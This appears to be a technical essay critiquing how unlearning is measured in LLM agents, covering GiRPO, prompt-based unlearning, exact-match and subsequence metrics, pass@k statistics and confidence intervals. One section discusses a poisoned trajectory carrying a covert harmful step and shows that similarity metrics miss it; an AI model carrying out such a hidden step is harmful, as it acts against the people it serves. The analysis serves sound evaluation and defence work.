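| DPO | 19.9% | 75.1% | 83.9% | 64.0% |
| NPO + GRPO | 12.2% | 67.4% | 82.5% | 70.3% |
| GiRPO | 1.4% | 60.5% | 88.4% | 87.0% |

The last column is task success minus exact match. At least this share of runs completed the task by a sequence other than the forgotten one. An agent that does nothing scores close to 0, and the original agent gets no credit for repeating the forgotten sequence.

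DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) trains the model to prefer an alternative run over the forget trajectory. NPO (Negative Preference Optimization) uses no alternative run. Like gradient ascent, it only makes the unwanted responses less likely, but its loss is meant to be gentler. These methods split the trajectory into separate steps. In one training item for the alarm-clock task, the agent is standing at the dresser with the clock in front of it, and picking up the clock is the action to unlearn. Training this way on every step of 650 tasks would explain why the agent stops doing them.

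The training data also contributed to the collapse. The data meant to preserve NPO's skills came from other kinds of task, so it contained no examples of other ways to clean an apple. When Shi and Wang added alternative runs of the cleaning tasks, NPO's success on them recovered to 87.9%, about the same as GiRPO's, although its exact match was 12.0% and its cooling skills suffered. The table therefore overstates GiRPO's lead in task success, but GiRPO's lead in exact match looks real.

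GiRPO penalises the forget trajectory for having a lower reward than the average of the agent's real runs, and it divides the shortfall by the spread of the real runs' rewards. If the real runs all have the same reward, the spread is 0 and the penalty would be unbounded, so GiRPO caps it.

That penalty applies to only one particular sequence. A run that opens a drawer first and then repeats the sequence still earns the full reward for finishing the task, so training gives the agent no direct reason to avoid near copies. This would explain why exact match almost disappeared while judged similarity stayed at 60.5%. Some of the remaining similarity comes from the task itself, but measuring how much would require a score for an agent that never saw the forget trajectories.

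GiRPO worked less well when the targets were 100 tasks scattered across all six categories. Exact match fell from 19.0% to 6.7%, but GRPO with no tasks to forget also lowered it to 12.0%, so more than half of the drop may have been largely unrelated to forgetting. The judge's similarity scores for the two methods were close, at 70.4% and 71.4%. NPO scored lower on both exact match (3.8%) and the judge's measure (64.0%), but its success rate fell by seven points on the target tasks and eleven on the others.

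On WebShop, Shi and Wang used a larger Qwen model, with seven billion parameters, and 100 target tasks out of 1,000:

| Method | Exact match | Judged similarity | Score | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original agent) | 19.4% | 86.5% | 76.9 | 68.1% |
| GRPO on other tasks | 15.5% | 85.6% | 72.1 | 62.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 6.2% | 83.1% | 60.3 | 54.5% |
| GiRPO | 3.9% | 79.5% | 81.4 | 76.2% |

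GiRPO has the lowest exact match of all the methods on this test, and the agent also became better at shopping. But judged similarity fell by only seven points. Rewording one query is enough to avoid an exact match, so these results don't show whether the agent bought different products or only reworded its queries. An owner who objects to the purchase would need to compare the products, which WebShop already records.

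### Trajectories that completed the task and trajectories that failed

Of the 650 cleaning trajectories, 595 completed the task and 55 did not. After GiRPO, the agent still exactly reproduced an average of 9 of the 595 per run over five runs, and none of the 55. The number it reproduced at least once could be higher than 9. Shi and Wang infer that successful behaviour is harder to unlearn because training has embedded it more deeply.

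That may be true, but the comparison doesn't include how often the agent repeated runs from each group before unlearning. Failed runs are often long, with the agent wandering without finding what it needs, and an agent would rarely repeat such a run step by step even without unlearning. If the original agent never repeated any of the 55, there was no repetition for unlearning to remove.

The success rates for the two groups are also misleading. Success fell from 100% to 92.9% on tasks with a completed forget trajectory and rose from 0% to 40% on tasks with a failed one. But the starting rates are 100% and 0% because Shi and Wang grouped the tasks by whether the recorded run had succeeded. Rerunning the original agent would also produce some failures in the first group and some successes in the second. The effect of unlearning is the difference between the unlearned agent's success rates and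 the rates from such a rerun, which Shi and Wang don't report.

They explain the loss in the first group by saying that the forget trajectory was the only successful path the agent had learned. Their figures contradict this, because the original agent succeeded in 91.5% of runs but repeated the forget trajectory in 33.9%. It therefore succeeded by a different sequence in more than half of all runs.

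The forget trajectories seem to be the original agent's own recorded runs, because 595 of the 650 (91.54%) were completed, which exactly matches that agent's success rate. The paper's examples are ordinary household runs with no covert step.

### The alarm clock and the empty drawer

Shi and Wang print one run from before unlearning and one from after it for the alarm-clock task. Before, the agent moves the clock from the dresser to the desk in four actions. After, it goes to drawer 3, opens it, finds nothing, and then performs the same four actions. (The headings above the two runs have them the other way round, but the captions and the text agree on this order.)

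If an agent looks in a drawer and then repeats the old sequence of actions, exact match is 0 and the sequence counts as forgotten. Few owners who objected to the old sequence would be satisfied with this. For example, if a household robot's walk to the medication cabinet reveals its owner's illness, an observer could still see the robot go there.

A measure based on the longest common subsequence would notice the repetition. This is the longest list of actions that occurs in both runs in the same order, with gaps allowed. Here it contains all four of the old actions. The documentation of Pydantic, a maker of Python software, turns it into a score:

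$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{LCS}}{\text{length of new run}}=\frac{4}{6},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{LCS}}{\text{length of forget trajectory}}=\frac{4}{4}.$$

Their harmonic mean, F1, is 0.8. *GeoAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that analyse maps, uses only a version of recall, which is 1 here. So the agent has mostly or entirely repeated itself, depending on whether the detour counts.

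Researchers developed these measures to test what an agent can do, not what it has forgotten. *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2025), which covers agents that operate apps and websites, calls exact matching potentially unfair because an agent often has to explore before it finds the right button. AndroidArena, a benchmark the survey describes, therefore accepts a run if the reference sequence occurs anywhere in it, in order. Exact matching underestimates an agent's ability, so using it to test forgetting makes the unlearning method look more effective than it is.

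### When one action is the harm

A common-subsequence measure can fail too, as the poisoned version of the alarm-clock run shows. Suppose the forget trajectory has five actions: go to the dresser, take the clock, start the microwave, go to the desk, put the clock down. Only the microwave matters. Here are two possible runs after unlearning, scored by the measures above and by Yagubyan's similarity, which is 1 minus the number of edits needed to turn one run into the other, divided by the length of the longer run:

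| New run | Exact match | Edit similarity | Recall | F1 | Microwave started? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same run without the microwave | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.89 | No |
| An empty drawer, then all five actions | 0 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.83 | Yes |

Exact match gives both runs the same score. Edit similarity and F1 wrongly score the safe run as closer to the forget trajectory than the harmful run is. Recall ranks the runs correctly, but the safe run still scores 0.80, which looks like poor forgetting. An LLM judge told to focus on strategy and tolerate small differences would probably rate both runs as nearly identical to the forget trajectory.

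The remedy is to look for the harmful action directly, by marking the covert step and counting the runs in which it appears. Some of the benchmarks in *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents* already measure success in a similar way, by marking a few critical states and ignoring everything between them. Starting the microwave is legitimate when the task is to heat an egg, so the rule for marking the step has to include the circumstances, for example "starts the microwave during a task that doesn't involve heating". The rule should also cover tasks other than the one in the forget trajectory, because Shi and Wang warn that the step could spread to similar situations. They use the poisoned run to motivate their work but report no such count, so their results don't show whether GiRPO would remove a covert step.

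Whole-sequence measures are still useful when the problem is the order of the actions rather than any single action. Recall over the sequence of places would be a sensible measure for the walk to the medication cabinet.

### A second look at unlearning prompts

Shi and Wang tried the prompt-based method of Ye and colleagues on their own targets. Exact match on cleaning tasks fell only from 33.85% to 29.38%, even though the agent received the forbidden list of actions again at every step. In the other five categories, exact match changed by at most 1.5 percentage points, and in two it rose slightly.

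Even the drop on cleaning tasks might be partly chance. Shi and Wang describe averages over five runs, but every percentage in this comparison works out to a whole number of tasks, as it would with one run per task. The two cleaning percentages, for example, correspond to 220 and 191 of 650 tasks. The margin of error on the difference would be about five points with one run per task, which is larger than the drop, and a little over two points with five independent runs.

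They then put up to 50 forget trajectories into one prompt, because an owner will often have more than one thing to forget. Exact match on cleaning tasks fell much further, to 16.15%, although they describe the result as a further loss of effectiveness. Task success did get worse, falling from 91.5% to 81.2%. But the share of runs that succeeded by another sequence rose from at least 57.7% to at least 65.1%, so the drop in exact match was not due only to failed runs. It is unclear whether the agent was obeying the list or was confused by a very long prompt. Testing an equally long list of irrelevant actions would help to separate the two.

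The retest is weaker evidence about Ye and colleagues' method than Shi and Wang suggest. Their reimplementation inserts the list into a fixed template and doesn't appear to use a trained conversion model. That model mattered in ALFWorld, as it did in GridWorld. Without it, efficacy for forgetting an item fell from 0.97–1 to 0.71–0.84. The agents also differ. The original method also deletes memory entries, but the small Qwen agent had learned its habits through training, so there was nothing to delete and the prompt had to override behaviour stored in the weights.

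Finally, Ye and colleagues used a search rule to tell the agent what to do, and counted whether it complied within five attempts. Shi and Wang told the agent only what not to repeat, and counted how often it repeated the sequence anyway. Their retest is good evidence that showing a small trained agent a forbidden sequence does little to stop the agent from repeating it. The retest doesn't contradict the high scores in the original paper, because it measured something else.

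## How does a first-attempt score differ from a score after five attempts?

Unlearning efficacy counts the forget targets that the agent has unlearned after five attempts. For most of their experiments, Ye and colleagues also report Unlearn@1, the share of forget targets unlearned after the first attempt. They include it because every attempt requires paid queries to a commercial language model. A method that needs five attempts may work as well in the end as one that needs a single attempt, but the owner pays for more queries.

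The two scores can be completely different. When Claude 3 Haiku had to forget one HotPotQA question, Unlearn@1 was 0 and efficacy was 1 for all three kinds of prompt. In GridWorld, the scores for forgetting one cell were almost the same. Such differences are easier to interpret if you know where the scores come from and what five attempts would achieve by chance.

### Pass@1 and pass@k

Ye and colleagues modelled Unlearn@1 on pass@1, a score for code generation. Pass@1 is pass@k with $k = 1$, where pass@k is the share of problems a language model solves when it writes $k$ programs for each. A problem counts as solved if at least one program passes its tests. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) took pass@k from earlier work and used it to score Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code. They tested Codex on HumanEval, a set of problems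 introduced in the same paper, and it solved 28.8% of them with one program each and 70.2% with 100.

The obvious way to measure pass@5 is to generate five programs per problem and see whether any of them works. Chen and colleagues warn that this can give a very noisy score. They generated $n=200$ programs per problem, counted the number $c$ that passed, and calculated

$$\text{pass@}k=\mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{\text{problems}}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right].$$

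The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ programs that contain no correct one. Suppose a model writes ten programs for a problem and three of them pass. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten, and 21 of these contain only failures, so

$$1-\frac{\binom{7}{5}}{\binom{10}{5}}=1-\frac{21}{252}\approx 0.917.$$

A simpler calculation, $1-0.7^5\approx 0.832$, uses the success rate of 0.3 directly, but Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased. It gives too low a figure on average because the curve $1-(1-p)^k$ flattens as $p$ rises, so overestimating $p$ raises the result by less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

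Efficacy appears to be the same kind of score with $k=5$. It is an any-run score, meaning a target passes if at least one attempt does. If each target gets only five attempts, the formula gives 1 when any attempt passes and 0 otherwise, which is the noisy estimate Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid.

Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that knows the tests pick the best of $k$ programs. Without the oracle, most of the benefit of generating more programs can disappear. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of problems with one program and 77.5% when the tests were used to pick from 100. It solved only 44.5% when the program with the highest average probability per token under the model was picked instead.

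In unlearning, the owner's check takes the place of the tests. A program that passes its tests will normally pass them again because the program stays the same, but an agent that avoids cabinet 6 in one run may open it in the next. Finding one good run among five is therefore much less useful than finding one good program.

### Do later attempts differ from the first?

A simple calculation from the published scores gives some idea of how the attempts relate to each other. Suppose that every target has the same chance $p$ of passing at each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The expected share of targets that pass within five attempts is then

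$$1-(1-p)^5.$$

If some targets are harder than others, the expected share is lower than the formula gives. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems that Codex solves with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per program. Applying the formula to their average, 0.36, gives an expected score of 0.89 after five programs. Calculating each problem separately and then averaging gives only 0.54, because five attempts hardly help with the third problem. The formula therefore gives the highest expected score for independent attempts whose chances of success stay fixed.

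In the table below, the scores come from Ye and colleagues, and the column for independent attempts is a calculation from their Unlearn@1:

| Forget target | Prompts and model | Unlearn@1 | Most to expect from five independent attempts | Reported efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ALFWorld trajectory | Examples, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.34 | 0.875 | 1 |
| One ALFWorld trajectory | Examples, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.50 | 0.969 | 1 |
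| HotPotQA questions about time | Examples, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.44 | 0.945 | 1 |
| One GridWorld cell | Examples, GPT-4o mini | 0.73 | 0.999 | 0.76 |
| One GridWorld cell | Code, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.87 | 1.000 | 0.89 |

In the first row, efficacy is higher than independent attempts should produce. Luck could explain this if there were only a few targets, and Ye and colleagues don't state the number. But if 0.34 is a simple proportion of targets, rounded to two decimals, there were at least 29, because no smaller number gives a proportion that rounds to 0.34. If attempts were independent, the chance that all 29 would pass within five attempts is about 2%.

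That suggests but doesn't prove that the later attempts were more likely to work than the first. The 0.34 is an estimate, and if the true chance per attempt were 0.5, all 29 targets would pass within five attempts about 40% of the time.

The single HotPotQA question is weaker evidence because, with one target, Unlearn@1 can only be 0 or 1, and one failed attempt gives a 0. Claude scored 0 with all three kinds of prompt, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation, but the result may still reflect something particular to that question.

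In GridWorld, by contrast, extra attempts helped little. With example-based prompts, GPT-4o mini failed to forget 27% of cells at the first attempt and 24% after four more. If the attempts had been independent and the cells equally hard, almost none would have been left, so the same cells must have kept failing. This happened throughout the main results for forgetting one cell or one route, where the extra attempts never raised the score by more than five percentage points for any combination of model and prompt. In further tests, which removed or altered parts of the method, the largest gain was twelve points, still far less than independent attempts would have produced.

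One plausible reason is that the agent infers the same wrong rule from the examples each time it sees them. Whatever the cause, an owner who paid for four more attempts at every failed cell would gain little.

A useful way to compare the two patterns is to calculate the share of first-attempt failures that later attempts fixed:

$$\frac{\text{efficacy}-\text{Unlearn@1}}{1-\text{Unlearn@1}}.$$

For GPT-4o mini and the GridWorld cells, later attempts fixed 0.03/0.27 of the first-attempt failures, or one in nine. In the main ALFWorld results, they fixed every first-attempt failure, since efficacy is always 1. Either the later attempts in ALFWorld were much better than those in GridWorld, or ALFWorld's check is easier to pass by accident. The second explanation doesn't fit well with the tests without the conversion model, at least for forgetting an item, because later attempts there fixed only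 9% to 38% of the first-attempt failures, depending on the model.

### How an unaltered agent can pass

An agent that has unlearned nothing can still pass a check by chance, and five attempts give it five chances to do so. This matters most when the check compares two runs whose results vary randomly.

Take a forgotten action sequence. Shi and Wang's household agent repeated its recorded sequence in 33.9% of cleaning runs before any unlearning. If the check consisted of one run, and any difference from the recorded sequence counted as forgetting, this unaltered agent would pass the first attempt 66% of the time. Within five attempts it could pass as often as

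$$1-0.339^5\approx 0.996.$$

An agent that hadn't been asked to forget anything would then normally score an efficacy close to 1. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because the agent repeats some sequences more reliably than others. These numbers don't apply to the results of Ye and colleagues, who tested other agents on a different kind of trajectory target. But the calculation shows why a perfect efficacy on trajectories means little without a control. The evaluator could run the same five checks on an unaltered agent and report both scores.

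The rule for forgetting a whole grid, which requires only that the agent take more steps than before, has the same weakness. If unlearning has no effect and the number of steps varies from run to run, with no ties, how often the agent passes depends on what "before" means.

- If "before" is a single earlier run, there are six runs in total, and each is equally likely to be the longest. The agent fails all five attempts only if the earlier run was the longest of the six, which has a probability of 1/6. It therefore passes at least once with probability 5/6.
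- If "before" is a fixed number equal to the agent's median, each attempt has a 1/2 chance of exceeding it. (When step counts vary symmetrically, the median is the same as the average.) The agent passes at least once with probability $1-(1/2)^5=31/32$.

The chance is lower with a single earlier run because all five attempts are compared with that same run. If it happened to be unusually long, each attempt is unlikely to take more steps. Step counts are whole numbers, so ties would lower both figures a little.

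With only one attempt, the unaltered agent passes half the time in either case, so a perfect Unlearn@1 is much stronger evidence of unlearning than a perfect efficacy. If a test had ten grids, each with a fixed median, an unaltered agent would get a perfect Unlearn@1 about 0.1% of the time and a perfect efficacy 73% of the time.

This kind of noise doesn't explain the published results for whole grids, because Unlearn@1 was also 1 for every model and prompt type, and the increases in steps were far larger than ordinary variation is likely to produce.

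### What counts as an attempt

Ye and colleagues don't say what changes between attempts. The owner might rerun the agent with the same unlearning prompt, ask the conversion model for a new one, or revise the old one after seeing what went wrong. Efficacy would mean something quite different in each case.

If each attempt is only a rerun, the agent does not improve between attempts. A pass on the fourth attempt means the agent followed the prompt once in four runs, and it will probably show the behaviour again soon. Efficacy then measures only whether the agent can avoid the behaviour. The owner wants to know whether it will do so consistently, so an every-run score, which requires every run to pass, would be closer to what the owner needs.

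Under this reading, a more erratic agent would also tend to score better. Chen and colleagues found a similar effect with code. For one of their models, the best temperature was 0.2 with one attempt per problem and 0.8 with 100, because a more varied set of programs is more likely to include one that works. An owner could similarly raise the efficacy of a mediocre unlearning prompt by turning up the temperature, without making the agent any more obedient.

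Trying a new prompt at each attempt is closest to pass@k, because the owner can keep the prompt that passed. But one pass is weak evidence that a prompt works. Suppose that every prompt keeps the agent away from the forget target in 34% of runs, and that the owner accepts the first prompt that passes. The owner will accept a prompt within five attempts for 87.5% of targets, but the agent will still show the behaviour in 66% of later runs. The accepted prompt therefore needs a second test on runs that weren't used to choose it.

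If the owner revises the prompt after each failure, later attempts should do better, and the pass@k formula no longer applies because it assumes all attempts are interchangeable. The ALFWorld scores are consistent with such revisions. The GridWorld scores look more like the result of rerunning the same prompt, although revisions that didn't help would produce them too. Training the conversion model used the agent's behaviour as feedback, but that doesn't show whether the owner revised the prompt between the five attempts.

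It is also unclear whether a target has to pass just once in the five attempts or has to pass at the end. In the published tables, Efficacy is never lower than Unlearn@1, as one would expect if a single pass were enough. In that case, an agent that passed the first check and failed the next four would count as having unlearned its target.

### How much retrying achieves on its own

Researchers studying how agents learn from failure have faced the same question, and their work offers a good control. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had an agent write a short note about what went wrong after each failed trial (one run from a fresh start), save the note and start the task again. Using GPT-3, the agent solved 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks within 12 trials.

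The comparison agent, which started again without writing any notes, also improved until its score levelled off between the sixth and seventh trials. The score rose partly because it is cumulative. A task counts as solved once the agent has solved it in any trial, so the total can never fall. On HotPotQA, however, none of the agents without notes ever solved a question that it had failed on the first trial.

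Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *VRL-Bench*, repeated both tests with GPT-4o mini, one of the models used in the unlearning experiments. They ran the same 134 ALFWorld tasks with up to six trials and 100 HotPotQA questions with up to five. Both versions of the agent shared the same first trial, so any later difference came from what they did after failing. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved so far:

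| Test and method | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 | Trial 5 | Trial 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, retrying only | 56.7 | 64.2 | 67.2 | 70.9 | 71.6 | 74.6 |
| ALFWorld, with notes | 56.7 | 68.7 | 76.1 | 76.1 | 76.1 | 76.1 |
| HotPotQA, retrying only | 36 | 42 | 44 | 47 | 50 | – |
| HotPotQA, with notes | 36 | 43 | 46 | 48 | 49 | – |

This time retrying did help on HotPotQA, and the agent without notes ended one point ahead. The score with notes rose from 36% to 49%, but the row above shows that the agent would have improved about as much without them, so the last row alone could make the notes seem more useful than they were.

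The agent's retries were also far from independent. Five independent trials could have brought the ALFWorld score to 98.5% and the HotPotQA score to 89%, but retrying brought them to only 71.6% and 50%. Of the tasks that the agent had failed at first, four retries solved 20 of 58 in ALFWorld and 14 of 64 in HotPotQA. In the main unlearning results for the same two test beds, however, later attempts fixed every first-attempt failure.

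Unlearning scores can rise between attempts even if the prompts don't improve, because forgetting an action sequence can be much easier to do by accident than completing a task. Bai and colleagues found that an agent never succeeded in the 304 ALFWorld runs where it exactly repeated an earlier failed sequence, and succeeded in 19.5% of the 704 runs where it changed the sequence. Changing the sequence was therefore necessary for success but usually not sufficient. If the aim is only to avoid an old sequence, any change is sufficient, so retrying alone should fix far more failures.

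An unlearning experiment could use Bai and colleagues' design. After a failed first attempt, the evaluator would revise the prompt in one condition and rerun the original prompt in the other, with the same number of attempts in each. Only the difference in scores between the two conditions would count as an effect of the revisions.

The difference could even be negative. In their main experiment, Bai and colleagues tested three newer models on WebShop and on MiniWoB, a collection of small tasks on web pages, with up to six trials. Writing notes did better than retrying without them in four of the six combinations of model and benchmark, and worse in two. On WebShop, notes raised GPT-5.4 nano's success from 39% to 55% but lowered GLM-4.7-FlashX's from 50% to 46%, a drop small enough to be chance. In one example, the notes kept the agent on a wrong approach, while the agent without notes happened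 to try a different product and succeeded.

### What the attempts cost

Cost was the reason for reporting Unlearn@1, but the two scores leave the cost uncertain. Consider the ALFWorld trajectories with an Unlearn@1 of 0.34 and an efficacy of 1, and suppose that the owner stops at the first pass. If every remaining target passes at the second attempt, the average is

$$0.34\times 1+0.66\times 2=1.66$$

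attempts per target. If they all need five, it is 3.64. The bill could therefore differ by a factor of more than two with exactly the same published scores. Reporting the share of targets unlearned after each of the five attempts would remove the uncertainty and would also show whether further attempts were still helping.

Attempts can also differ in how many tokens they use. On WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano needed an average of 4.2 trials with notes and 4.8 without, counting each unsolved task as seven trials, but it used about 78,500 tokens per task with notes and 21,700 without. An owner who revises an unlearning prompt after each failure may face a similar increase, because someone or something has to read the failed run and write the revision. An evaluator who wants to compare resource use should report the number of queries or tokens as well as attempts.

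## How do prompt counts, target counts and reruns change the result?

Ye and colleagues varied how many candidate prompts they generated for each unlearning request and how many targets the agent had to forget. They also reported results for some settings more than once, which shows how much a score changes between measurements. Some of these changes are as large as the reported effects.

### How the conversion model learns

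The conversion model, which turns the owner's request into an unlearning prompt, starts out as GPT-Neo-2.7B, a small open model from 2021. Its training has three steps:

1. The model writes $m$ prompts for a request, and the experimenters label each one "preferred" or "dispreferred" depending on whether it works on the agent.
2. They pair every preferred prompt with every dispreferred one. If $p$ prompts worked and $q$ failed, the request yields $p\times q$ pairs.
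3. They fine-tune the model on these pairs with the DPO loss:

$$L=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_p\mid x)}{\pi_{base}(y_p\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_q\mid x)}{\pi_{base}(y_q\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_p$ a preferred prompt and $y_q$ a dispreferred one. $\pi_\phi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{base}$ is its original version, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model can move from the original. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write $y_p$ and less likely to write $y_q$.

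With three prompts, a request yields two pairs if one or two of them work, and no pairs if all three work or all three fail. Some pairs may arise by chance. Suppose the experimenters label each prompt after a single run, and each of the three prompts works in 80% of runs. About 48% of requests will yield pairs, and these will teach the model to prefer one prompt over another that is just as good.

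The size of the conversion model matters too. GPT-2 Medium, with only 345 million parameters, reached an efficacy of 0.81 to 0.86 after fine-tuning, depending on the test bed, while GPT-Neo reached 0.86 to 0.90 without fine-tuning.

### One prompt per request

Ye and colleagues normally set $m$ to 3, but they also tried 1 and 5. These are the results for GPT-4o mini:

| Forget target | Efficacy, $m=1$ | $m=3$ | $m=5$ | Unlearn@1, $m=1$ | $m=3$ | $m=5$ |
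|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GridWorld cell | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| One ALFWorld item | 0.81 | 1 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| HotPotQA questions about time | 0.88 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| HumanEval logic problems | 0.85 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Claude and Llama followed the same pattern. Across all three models, increasing the number of prompts from one to three raised efficacy by 9 to 30 percentage points. Increasing it from three to five never added more than two points to either score. This assumes that an efficacy printed as "9.98" should read 0.98.

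Ye and colleagues say that a single prompt limits the diversity of the guidance, while five prompts add mostly redundancy. But the scores with three prompts were already between 0.92 and 1, so a fourth and fifth prompt could have raised them only slightly, whether or not they were redundant.

The training procedure suggests another reason for the poor results with one prompt. A single prompt either works or fails, so either $p$ or $q$ is 0, and the request yields no pairs. Adding requests doesn't help, because each also has only one prompt. Without pairs to train on, the conversion model should stay as it was before fine-tuning.

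If that were the whole explanation, one prompt per request should score about the same as a conversion model without fine-tuning, which Ye and colleagues tested separately. The table shows efficacy averaged over the three language models:

| Forget target | One prompt per request | No fine-tuning | No conversion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GridWorld cell | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| One ALFWorld item | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
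| HotPotQA questions about time | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| HumanEval logic problems | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The prediction holds on HotPotQA and roughly on HumanEval. But in GridWorld and ALFWorld, a conversion model fine-tuned with one prompt per request did much worse than one without fine-tuning, and slightly worse than using no conversion model. For example, with GPT-4o mini and one GridWorld cell, efficacy was 0.72 with one prompt and 0.75 without a conversion model, and Unlearn@1 was 0.63 in both cases. The lack of pairs can explain why training didn't help, but not why the fine-tuned model scored below the untrained one.

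The $m$ prompts may also be used after training. If the owner generates $m$ prompts for a new target and keeps one that works, an untrained model with three tries will do better than one with a single try. Alternatively, the experimenters may have paired a working prompt for one request with a failed prompt for another, which could make the model worse than before because the loss treats both prompts as answers to the same request. Ye and colleagues describe neither procedure.

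Testing $m=2$ would help separate the effect of having pairs from the effect of diversity, because two is the smallest number of prompts that can yield a pair. If the pairs matter, most of the improvement should appear between one prompt and two. If diversity matters, three prompts should still do clearly better than two. Each condition would need the same number of training pairs, since a larger $m$ produces more of them. If each prompt works with probability $s$, a request yields $m(m-1)s(1-s)$ pairs on average. For $s=0.5$, that is 0 pairs with one prompt, 0.5 with two, 1.5 with three and 5 with five.

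### Scores from one, two or three targets

If each of $n$ targets passes or fails once, the score can only be a multiple of $1/n$. This is easy to see in the Unlearn@1 scores for small numbers of questions and programming problems, which were the same for all three kinds of prompt:

| Test bed and model | One target | Two targets | Three targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, GPT-4o mini and Llama | 1 | 1 | 1 |
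| HotPotQA, Claude | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| HumanEval, GPT-4o mini | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HumanEval, Claude and Llama | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

Each score in the last row corresponds to exactly one forgotten problem, although the scores appear to decline steeply. This pattern could mean that forgetting gets harder with more targets, or just that the added problems were harder than the original one.

These scores are weak evidence about other targets of the same kind. The 95% confidence interval for the pass rate is 21% to 100% for one pass out of one, 9% to 91% for one out of two, and 6% to 79% for one out of three. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. The intervals overlap so much that the scores are no evidence of a decline.

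These intervals use Wilson's formula. The more common one takes the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a score $\bar s$,

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{\bar s(1-\bar s)}{n}},$$

and adds and subtracts 1.96 times this amount. At a score of 0 or 1 the standard error is 0, so one success out of one would look like certainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend Wilson's formula or a simple Bayesian interval instead. They simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and found that the common formula was too confident throughout. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

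For a perfect score, the lower end of Wilson's interval is

$$\frac{n}{n+1.96^2}.$$

That is 72% for 10 targets and 88% for 29. It takes 73 targets to reach 95%. The many efficacy scores of 1 in the published tables could therefore be strong or weak evidence, depending on the target counts, which Ye and colleagues mostly don't report.

When an agent has to forget several targets, readers also need to know whether the score counts each target separately or requires the agent to forget all of them. If an agent avoids each of ten cells with probability 0.98, independently, it avoids all ten only $0.98^{10}$, or 82%, of the time. With example-based prompts, GPT-4o mini's efficacy was 0.76 for one cell and 0.74 for five. If the score required avoiding all five and the cells were independent, efficacy for five would have been about $0.76^5$, or 0.25. So either the score counts cells separately,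 or the agents that failed did so on most of their cells.

Neither way of counting explains the results for code-based prompts. Efficacy was 0.89 or 0.90 for forgetting one cell, depending on the model, but 0.97 to 0.99 for forgetting five. Five shouldn't be easier to forget than one, so the cells, the prompts or the measurement must have differed.

Changing the number of targets also changes the retained tasks. Llama answered 85% of the retained HotPotQA questions correctly before unlearning, 96% after forgetting two categories and 80% after forgetting three. Ye and colleagues give only one "before" figure for both cases, although forgetting a third category removes its questions from the retained set. The rise to 96% may mean only that the remaining questions were easier. Such a comparison can reflect a change in the questions as well as over-unlearning, unless the evaluator uses exactly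 the same questions before and after.

### The same setting, measured again

Ye and colleagues report their full method (a fine-tuned conversion model and three prompts per request) in their main results and again as the baseline in later tests. For Claude 3 Haiku, the Unlearn@1 scores with natural-language prompts often disagree:

| Forget target | Main results | Baseline in the test without the conversion model | Baseline in the test without fine-tuning |
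|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA questions about time | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| HumanEval logic problems | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| One ALFWorld item | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| One GridWorld cell | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The figures in the test of different values of $m$ exactly match those in the third column, so they probably come from the same measurements. Ye and colleagues don't mention these differences or give confidence intervals.

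The disagreement affects two of their conclusions. They describe Claude as weaker at unlearning than the other models, and its HotPotQA score in the main results is 0.67, compared with 0.86 for Llama and 1 for GPT-4o mini. But in the test without the conversion model, the baselines are 0.96 for Claude, 0.93 for Llama and 0.97 for GPT-4o mini, so Claude no longer appears weaker.

They also conclude that both the conversion model and its fine-tuning are essential. For Claude on HotPotQA, removing the conversion model lowered Unlearn@1 from 0.96 to 0.72, and removing only the fine-tuning lowered it from 0.92 to 0.75. But both reduced scores are higher than the 0.67 in the main results, so compared with that figure, both changes would count as improvements. The conclusion still looks sound because efficacy fell in every test bed and with every model, but the size of the benefit at the first attempt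 is uncertain.

Bad luck with individual questions is a poor explanation for the gap between 0.67 and 0.96. The table that contains the 0.67 has eight different scores below 1. If they all come from the same set of questions, with one result per question, the set must have at least 78 questions, because no smaller set could produce all eight scores. With 78 questions, the gap would be 23 questions, or about five standard errors if the questions are independent.

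A cause that affects many questions at once is more likely. The experimenters may have trained a new conversion model, used a different prompt for the whole category or picked other questions. The company behind the model may also have changed it between experiments. A new prompt alone would be enough to change dozens of answers together. In that case, the number of prompts matters more than the number of questions, and each score may come from only one prompt.

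Scores vary between measurements even without unlearning. Before unlearning, Llama answered 85% of the retained HotPotQA questions in the experiment with one target and 89% in the experiment with two or three targets. The retained sets differed by only one or two questions, which can't explain a four-point gap unless the sets were very small. The losses attributed to forgetting one question with natural-language prompts were three points or less, so they could be ordinary variation.

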